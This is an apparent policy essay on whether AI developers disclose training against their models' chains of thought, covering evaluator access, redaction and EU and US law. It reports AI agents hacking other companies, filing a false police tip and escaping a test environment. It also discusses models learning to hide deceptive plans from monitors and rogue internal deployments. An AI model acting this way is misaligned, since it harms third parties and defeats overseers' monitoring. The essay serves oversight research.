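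If developers disclose test scores, they might train their models to do well on the tests. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly for this reason. They also expect that if a company gamed one indicator and neglected the others, its results would be visibly inconsistent. But each company can then choose the test that suits it, and outsiders can't easily compare the results. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to report results on one public set of tests that stays the same from model to model, along with any newer tests they prefer. The evaluations that Guan and colleagues released could serve as the public set. Developers would also have to report whether they had trained on those tests or on similar tasks, so that readers could interpret the scores.

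Disclosure does not oblige a company to act on bad results. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI reported Astra's reduced monitorability, drew considerable criticism for it, and released the model anyway. They take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

Concern for reputation could even discourage companies from looking for errors. Heron 2's developer searched every episode and has to report 50,000 exposures. A competitor with a training run of the same size could inspect 100 random episodes, find nothing and appear to have the better record. The form could correct for this by prominently showing the largest number of exposures that the search can't rule out with 95% confidence. For exposures that both searches can detect, that figure would be about 50,000 for Heron 2 and nearly 300,000 for the competitor, which could lower its figure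 only by checking more episodes.

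## Can a developer answer without giving away its methods?

To match the detail of Heron 2's disclosure, developers would have to reveal facts they usually keep private. Rivals can train their own models on raw CoTs. The training recipe, meaning the graders, the tasks and the amount of RL, shows how a developer gets its results. The architecture, or design of the network, may also be worth copying. An answer about training against the CoT can reveal one of these without revealing the others, so a developer that cites trade secrets should be able to say which one it is protecting.

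### The case for hiding raw CoTs

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes it as writing a long internal chain of thought before it responds. Users could see at most a summary of that text. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's reasons for hiding the full text, which were user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping open the option of monitoring the chain of thought. He took competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop. As a software developer, he disliked the decision because customers paid for the hidden tokens and couldn't see how the model had handled a complicated prompt.

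In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts in unaltered form, so the company "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the CoT. Three months later it introduced deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on reasoning that a judge has approved for applying safety rules. This is hard to reconcile with the word "any". But OpenAI evidently saw no conflict between keeping the CoTs secret for competitive reasons and stating how it treated them in training.

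The competitive reason has become more convincing since then. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces reasoning to train on even though the real CoT stays hidden. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model.

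Anthropic has an interest in this account, which it uses to argue for export controls on chips, but Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar extraction attempts in the same month. If rivals work this hard to get an imitation of the reasoning, the original is presumably worth more to them.

Hiding the text doesn't protect it completely. *What Is Reasoning*, a programmer's blog post, discusses a 2026 paper that showed how to extract reasoning traces from closed models. The campaigns are still a good reason not to publish raw CoTs, and some reason to protect graders' rubrics. But they don't justify withholding a sentence about whether graders received the CoT, because nobody can train a model on that sentence.

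Another reason for secrecy, according to Davies and Bearman, is that models sometimes write dangerous information in the CoT and leave it out of the answer. A model might work out how to make a poison and then refuse to explain it, in which case publishing the CoT would reveal what the model refused to share.

### How publication could spoil the evidence

Publishing CoTs could also make them less honest. Suppose a company's support assistant politely approves a refund after writing in its CoT that the customer is probably lying. The remark does no harm, and may be useful, if only a monitor reads it, but if customers can read it, someone will post a screenshot. The easiest fix is a grader that lowers the reward for insulting remarks in the CoT, which is direct pressure. The model might then suspect customers less often, or it might only stop writing down its suspicions.

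*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, lists this and competitive advantage as OpenAI's two main incentives for hiding o1's CoT. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested avoiding the problem by having a separate model summarise or sanitise the CoT for display. The company can then change what users see without changing how it trains the reasoning model. But a sanitised summary is nearly useless to an outsider who wants to know whether training has changed the original CoT.

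It is hard to say how strong the motive is in practice. Anyone can read the raw CoTs of an open-weight model, and DeepSeek graded R1's for harmful content. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight, but OpenAI warned developers instead of grading the CoTs. A company can evidently resist the motive, at least for a model that isn't its main product.

Showing raw chains of thought to a few evaluators should give a developer much less motive to train on them than showing them to customers would. But if evaluators publish alarming extracts, the developer still has a reason to want fewer such passages in the next model. Evaluators therefore have to ask about the training as well as read the text.

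### What each answer gives away

The table sets out what a rival would learn from increasingly detailed answers about graders and filters.

| What the developer publishes | Raw CoTs | Graders and tasks | Amount of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No grader or filter received the CoT" | Nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| "Yes", with the purpose | Nothing | That the developer saw some use in it | Nothing |
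| Share of episodes in each stage | Nothing | An outline of the stages | Nothing |
| Share and number of episodes | Nothing | An outline of the stages | The total, by division |
| Grader instructions and weights | Nothing | A large part of the recipe | Nothing |
| A sample of what graders received | Some, if graders received any | Example tasks, and perhaps instructions | Nothing |

Rivals can do little with the knowledge that a developer did not train on its model's chain of thought (CoT). They could gain more from a developer that says it did, if they learn that rewarding some property of the CoT made the model better. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for silence when the true answer is no, and a somewhat better one when it is yes. A company might also stay silent because it is unsure of the facts, or because it declines to answer in every case so that its silence never gives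 anything away.

The developers' conduct suggests that shares of episodes are safe to publish. Anthropic published figures of 8% and less than 0.01%, and OpenAI published 1.5%, though both kept far more of their training private than DeepSeek or Mistral did. The open-weight companies named their rewards and in some cases explained how they calculated them. OpenAI or Anthropic might lose more by publishing a full recipe, because a company that gives away its weights has already chosen to give up much of its advantage, and a recipe from the leading developer is probably worth more. But answering a question about graders requires disclosing much less than the open-weight companies did.

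The amount of RL is a harder case. If a developer reports both a share and a count, anyone can work out the total:

total episodes = exposed episodes ÷ share exposed

If a company reported that 150,000 episodes were exposed and that they made up 1.5% of the run, readers could calculate that the run had 10 million episodes. Reporting only the percentage would avoid this, but it may not be enough to judge the harm, because 1.5% of a very large run can be a lot of training. Redwood Research's reviewer called the scale of the RL the most important fact missing from OpenAI's 2026 analysis of its accidental grading of chains of thought. OpenAI's staff knew the scale but kept it private for commercial reasons.

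OpenAI partly avoided giving away its methods by comparing quantities without stating them. It said that nearly all its experiments with deliberate grading of chains of thought had more affected samples than any released model. Readers can learn what they need to know about the size of the exposure from such a comparison, while rivals learn at most an upper limit on the total. The comparison works only for effects that the experiments measured, but OpenAI could test for others, such as whether a model stops mentioning bad goals, without revealing more about the size of its training.

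Nothing in the table involves the model's architecture, so a developer can't reasonably cite the need to protect its architecture as a reason to say nothing about its graders. Architecture does matter for the separate request that companies report opaque serial depth. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural details with outside evaluators if those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks".

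That warning is plausible. Someone who has seen thousands of grader prompts can't easily memorize them, but they could easily remember that a network runs its layers four times. Even a ratio could reveal the design, since a rival that learns a model's depth has quadrupled can guess that its layers are looped. It therefore makes sense for developers to publish less about the architecture and show more to a few outsiders.

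### METR's review of Anthropic in 2025

Greenblatt proposed this compromise in 2025 for companies that consider the details too sensitive to publish. The best-documented example is METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4. The review explicitly covered training against the chain of thought.

METR received a draft of the report on August 20, 2025, along with Anthropic's proposed cuts for the public version. A small METR team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also gave the team a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 fell short of a dangerous level of autonomy.

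In the assurance checklist, METR asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each item and to explain briefly. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers. This is sensible because an employee who knows that an answer is wrong can speak up even if METR can't tell. For interviews, Anthropic openly asked on Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. Being able to approach others mattered because volunteers aren't a random sample, but METR managed only one interview before publication.

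METR then asked for more detail on five topics, including the extent of training pressure that could affect the CoT. That request led Anthropic to correct its first answer. METR also asked about the growth in computing power between models. It received estimates and some of the method behind them but couldn't directly verify the numbers.

Anthropic cut details about how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR judged whether the cuts were limited and justified, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It agreed that the missing details could plausibly help competitors. In one place it asked for a summary of what Anthropic had cut, and the final report then stated that METR had seen an estimate of the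 growth in computing power, without giving the figure.

Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR couldn't publish the checklist answers, but it did write that, according to those answers, training had put pressure on these models to hide misaligned reasoning "to a limited extent". Readers didn't learn which graders were responsible, in what share of episodes, or at what stage of training.

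This result was vaguer than it needed to be, since Anthropic published a percentage for a later accident, apparently without harm. But the review did improve the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic addressed many of the original issues in its revisions, before the public saw either document.

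METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report. It published the review a month before Anthropic disclosed the larger of that model's two exposure errors. An outsider who reads an unredacted report still sees only what the company has found and written down, and would have to inspect the training data to catch an accident nobody has noticed.

### Four developers in one exercise

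METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw CoTs. Each also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was making progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

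METR's summary of what the companies provided doesn't mention graders or rewards. But knowing whether a company had trained on its model's CoT would affect METR's conclusions, because METR was asking whether agents might attempt harmful actions as well as whether they could. If a company had trained its model to leave bad intentions out of the CoT, the raw text would be weaker evidence of the model's motives.

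The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response. But they could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR noted this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

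A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began the exercise and dropped out. A public withdrawal would warn readers, which is presumably why companies wanted the option to leave silently. That option is a serious weakness when the question may embarrass companies, such as whether they penalised bad thoughts.

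METR was unusually frank in saying that it offered the exit partly to preserve its working relationships, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also said that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. A careful author would cut most such claims anyway, but they could include a vague suspicion that a company had graded CoTs, which other outsiders might want to investigate.

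### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Under the pledge, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), they would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun this work. Anthropic said some relevant information, including details about computing power and training, is too sensitive to publish, so evaluators would see it and publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" instead.

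Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six METR employees' conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with more limited pilots. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms most fully.

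| Evaluator | What it sees | Limits on publication | Training against the CoT in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access, including internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto conclusions | Yes in principle, since the pledge covers training |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Raw CoTs, selected alignment tests, transcripts from past training and testing, safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Not directly, since the subject is OpenAI's alignment tests |
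| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Models throughout training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays, but Apollo can explain its working conditions | Partly, since it will ask what training encourages |

At OpenAI, Apollo's pilot comes closest to addressing the question. Its team of six will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them, and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. A grader that punished stated intentions to subvert would be relevant to both questions. But Apollo doesn't list the inputs to OpenAI's graders among the things it will inspect, so it could report effects of such a grader without establishing whether one existed.

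Transluce may find relevant evidence in the transcripts from past training runs. But a transcript shows what the model wrote, not necessarily what the grader received, and the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI involved what the grader received. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. This is useful because a refusal to show grader inputs would become public.

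If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem, because a company may try a new grading method on a model it hasn't released, and a warning would be most useful during those early experiments.

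Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge. Transluce expects a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

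### How redaction has worked so far

None of these arrangements has yet produced a public finding on training against the CoT. The closest precedent for how they would handle training secrets is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

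The same reason would cover the design of many graders. A comparable report on CoT training might give METR's verdict that the pressure was small and leave out nearly all the support for it. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether any finding depended heavily on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers at least know roughly where the gaps are, which wasn't always true in the exercise with four developers.

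An evaluator with access to a developer's private text can also find that the public version is misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic stated in its public August report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Many published statements about CoT training are likewise defensible as worded but may leave the wrong impression. An evaluator who has seen the facts can correct that impression without publishing them.

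### Can readers trust what they can't check?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed that standard.

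Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The operational criterion is awkward for METR, which reports that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models) that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR has also acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with these companies. A reader of the METR exercise commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

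Transluce's terms make it dependent in other ways. Its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each person Transluce sends. Security screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but the same power would let a company turn away an inconvenient investigator.

METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't merely repeat what companies tell it. Its questions led Anthropic to admit that training had put pressure on Opus 4's reasoning, and it said publicly that Anthropic's wording on research speed was less informative than it should have been. But readers see only the criticism that METR chose to make and was free to publish, and they can't estimate how much is missing. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight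 or accountability". Its access has improved a great deal since, but it has no more power to compel answers than it had then.

More access alone won't make a conclusion checkable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. A second evaluator could repeat a test on grader inputs even if the public never sees the inputs. If the two evaluators worked separately and reported the same result, readers would have reason to doubt it only if they distrusted both evaluators or suspected that the company had given both the same incomplete records.

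Random sampling of grader inputs would suit this arrangement well. An evaluator that checked a random sample of 3,000 episodes from a finished training run and found no exposure could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the run's episodes were exposed. The size of the run hardly affects that limit, provided the run is much larger than the sample. The evaluator could publish the result without revealing the total number of episodes, the tasks, the grader instructions or any CoT text.

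The evaluator could also judge the fact OpenAI withheld, by stating whether an exposure of the permitted size would exceed the amount of grading that changed a model's behaviour in published experiments. To do this, it would need to know the total privately and draw its sample from the complete record of what graders received, because a company that had missed a faulty environment might leave it out of a list prepared for inspection. METR's access at Anthropic seems broad enough for that, but Transluce would have to ask OpenAI's permission.

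## Does any law require an answer?

As of December 5, 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI in the European Union or the United States specifically requires a developer to publish whether it trained on its model's CoT. The EU comes closest: under its code of practice, developers give a regulator part of this information in confidence. OpenAI can refuse if Transluce asks for the text that OpenAI's graders received, but a regulator with legal powers wouldn't need the company's permission to get it.

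### The EU's model report

The EU's AI Act is binding, but developers can choose how to show they comply. One way is to sign a voluntary code written by independent experts, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety and security chapter, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

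Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and the Commission's current list doesn't include DeepSeek, MiniMax or Alibaba. So some of the companies that have published the most about rewarding CoTs haven't signed the code.

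Before a signatory puts an advanced model on the EU market, it must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include a high-level description of the training method and how it differs from the one used for the signatory's other models. The chapter doesn't mention graders or rewards here, so a signatory could probably satisfy this requirement by writing that it used reinforcement learning.

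The requirement to describe safety mitigations and their limitations is more demanding. One limitation the chapter mentions is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify. This is very close to the worry about penalising bad thoughts. A developer that adopted such a penalty as a safety measure would have to report it, and ought to mention the risk of obfuscation. A length penalty isn't a safety measure, so a developer could leave it out of this part.

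Developers must also report changes that affect how risks should be assessed, for instance "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" or if a new architecture makes models much more capable or efficient. OpenAI would presumably have to report GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability under this requirement. Constantin wrote that the code turns the 2025 position paper's request for monitorability reporting into a filing to the AI Office. This roughly describes the effect, but a developer could report that a model's CoT is less legible without disclosing that a grader had caused it.

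The model report must also justify why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If a company argues that a dangerous plan would show up in the CoT, one of those conditions would be training that taught the model to leave such plans out, so the company should have to address it. This is an interpretation, since the chapter doesn't state it explicitly.

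The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary has to include the risk results and the mitigations, but it does not have to include the training method, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The Office could therefore know about a grader for years without the public knowing.

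Signatories also have to give some independent evaluators free access to the CoTs of their most capable models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Like METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol, this access wouldn't show the evaluators what the graders received.

The AI Act itself may go further than the code. Its Annex XI requires documentation of the training process, including the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". In RL, a model is trained to optimise its reward, so the phrase arguably covers a grader that reads the CoT. The AI Office can also request this documentation from companies that haven't signed the code.

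According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to request information and access to models, took effect on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4, into compliance. A request from the AI Office is now probably the most direct legal way to get an answer.

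### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, doesn't mention chains of thought. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises its main duties. Developers of the largest models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report on each new model, and report certain incidents to the state. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the transparency report can be part of a system card. The law doesn't require the card to describe rewards, so a card can comply in full without saying whether the developer trained on the model's chains of thought.

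The table applies the EU and California rules to Heron 2, the invented model whose full disclosure appeared earlier. Neither set of rules directly addresses most of these cases, so the entries are interpretations.

| Fact about Heron 2 | EU model report (to the AI Office) | California transparency report (public) |
|---|---|---|
| A filter removed 9,000 examples with plans to deceive | Probably required, with its limitations | Probably not required |
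| A length penalty applied to 2 million episodes | At most a phrase about the training method | Not required |
| A bug exposed 50,000 episodes to a preference model | Required only if it weakens the case that the risks are acceptable | Not required |
| Monitorability fell from 0.72 to 0.66 | Probably required if CoT monitoring is one of the mitigations | Required only if it matters to the summary of catastrophic risks |

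In Europe, the company would have to report the filter because the code lists filtering training data as a safety mitigation. One of the code's examples is removing data that could lead to unfaithful CoTs. Heron 2's filter might instead make CoTs less faithful by teaching the model to leave deceptive plans out of its reasoning, but the company would still have to describe it.

SB 53 could still apply to CoT training because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promises not to show CoTs to graders, breaking that promise could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. A company that makes no such promise avoids this risk, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

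SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception would probably protect Anthropic's unqualified denial in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already disclosed one exposure error in the system card and apparently hadn't found the other.

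A court might judge a similar denial differently today. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have now found exposures they didn't know about, so the court might not think it reasonable to deny any exposure without checking first. On that reading, the law would require a developer to check before making a claim, but a developer that makes no claim would not have to check.

The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out the annual third-party audits that an earlier California bill would have required. The state therefore has no routine way to find out that a published statement is wrong, and it may have to rely on employees to report errors. The law extended employees' whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

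New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. None of these duties is specific to chains of thought.

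Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require them. An auditor checking whether a developer follows its framework might ask to see grader inputs if the framework includes a commitment about CoT training, but would have less reason to ask otherwise.

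### Is an accidental exposure a reportable incident?

A bug that passes chains of thought to a grader probably isn't a serious incident under most of these definitions. The EU code sets reporting deadlines for serious incidents according to the harm, such as a death, a serious cybersecurity breach or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the bug doesn't itself cause any of these.

The code could still require a report, because signatories must update a model report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting the risks. Whether an exposure does so depends on how much the company's argument relied on the CoT. A company that called faithful reasoning helpful but not crucial, as Anthropic did in 2025, might not have to update its report after an exposure, but a company that openly relied on CoT monitoring would.

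An exposure could also become reportable after an incident. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's servers and the monitor misses it because the CoT never mentioned the plan. The code requires a root cause analysis that covers failed mitigations, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If an accidental exposure had taught the model to leave out such plans, the exposure would belong in that analysis, though it would be hard to establish the connection.

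A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 lists four types of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which is closer to obfuscation, is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring outside a test designed to elicit this. According to Goodwin, the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

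A grading error is a mistake by staff, so it doesn't meet this definition. The model's later behaviour might meet it, if the model concealed a dangerous plan from a monitor. But a developer can report only the concealment it notices, and it is less likely to notice when training has taught the model to hide its plans well. A duty to report only the model's deception would therefore work worst in the most serious cases.

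The same analysis applies in New York and Illinois to the extent that they define critical safety incidents as California does. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different definition, which included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An exposure on the scale of Claude Mythos Preview's 8% is arguably a failure of a control, but Anthropic could have replied that it didn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

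### What Congress has asked for

Federal law adds little so far. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the White House's system for reviewing frontier models before release as voluntary.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might be able to inspect grader inputs without the company's agreement, which Transluce needs. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

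Two senators wrote to OpenAI within about a week of Astra's release. Blumenthal (2026) asked what OpenAI had done to assess how "recurrent depth" would affect oversight, and why it had released a model that was harder to monitor. He also called for mandatory independent audits under his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. None of his seven questions is about whether a grader saw the model's chain of thought.

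Senator Chris Van Hollen's letter followed on September 10. TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI* reports that he asked OpenAI to explain publicly what risk standards it had used to approve Astra, and to give technical information to three federal agencies. He set a deadline of September 17 and wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it couldn't show that they were sufficiently monitorable. This demand is stronger than any in current disclosure law, but it again concerns the finished model, and TMTPost's account mentions no question about training rewards.

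A letter from a member of Congress has no legal force by itself. In August, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, members of the House asked OpenAI for information. According to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office, OpenAI responded by pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post, its technical reports and outside research. A company can likewise answer a question about CoT training by citing a system card that doesn't settle the question.

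### Should the law require it?

Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025). Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each may fear losing to a competitor that doesn't. They argue that the right response depends on the "monitorability tax", which is how much a developer loses by keeping its models monitorable compared with how much society gains. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement may be enough. If it is large, companies will be tempted to break such an agreement, and governments may need domestic rules or an international agreement.

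Delaney and colleagues are mainly concerned about a shift to models that don't reason in human language, but their argument also applies to graders that score the chain of thought during training. Penalising bad thoughts can make a model look better behaved, and a company that refuses to do it can't tell whether its rivals have refused too. A legal duty to disclose would let companies find out. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building ways to verify compliance now, however much developers turn out to sacrifice by keeping their models' reasoning monitorable.

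Another argument is that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability after something goes wrong. Winter (2026) makes this argument in *Suspicious Minds*, a *Lawfare* article written with Cullen O'Keefe. The article opens with the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, Anthropic's submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini hacked several companies from a test environment. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its CoT monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if it had been running.

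Investigators of such an incident would want to know how far they can trust the agent's CoT, much as they would want to know whether someone had edited a company's emails. The answer depends partly on whether training rewarded or penalised the CoT's content. This seems a good reason to require developers at least to keep records of what their graders received, because nobody can reconstruct deleted records after an incident.

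Industry has generally preferred voluntary norms, and the Frontier Model Forum presents its recommendations on monitorability as voluntary. Meta called the EU code too restrictive, and xAI said the parts it didn't sign were overreach. These complaints concern the code as a whole, and answering a question about graders would add little work to writing a model report.

A better objection is that the subject isn't ready for a legal definition. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning on selected reasoning counts as direct pressure, and nobody knows how much pressure does harm. A law that banned training against the CoT could prohibit Anwar and Bakker's method, which makes reasoning more informative, yet permit a filter that makes it less informative. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build evidence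 for later regulation. By that logic, the uncertainty is a reason to require disclosure rather than impose a ban, because the disclosures would help show which kinds of training do harm.

If developers had to report every exposure they found but didn't have to search for any, their safest legal strategy would be not to look. Regulators could avoid this by requiring a minimum search and not penalising errors that developers find and report themselves.

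The EU could ask for an answer without a new law. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. The code already requires a description of the training method, and the Commission could add a line on which graders and filters received the CoT, in what share of cases, and how the developer checked this.
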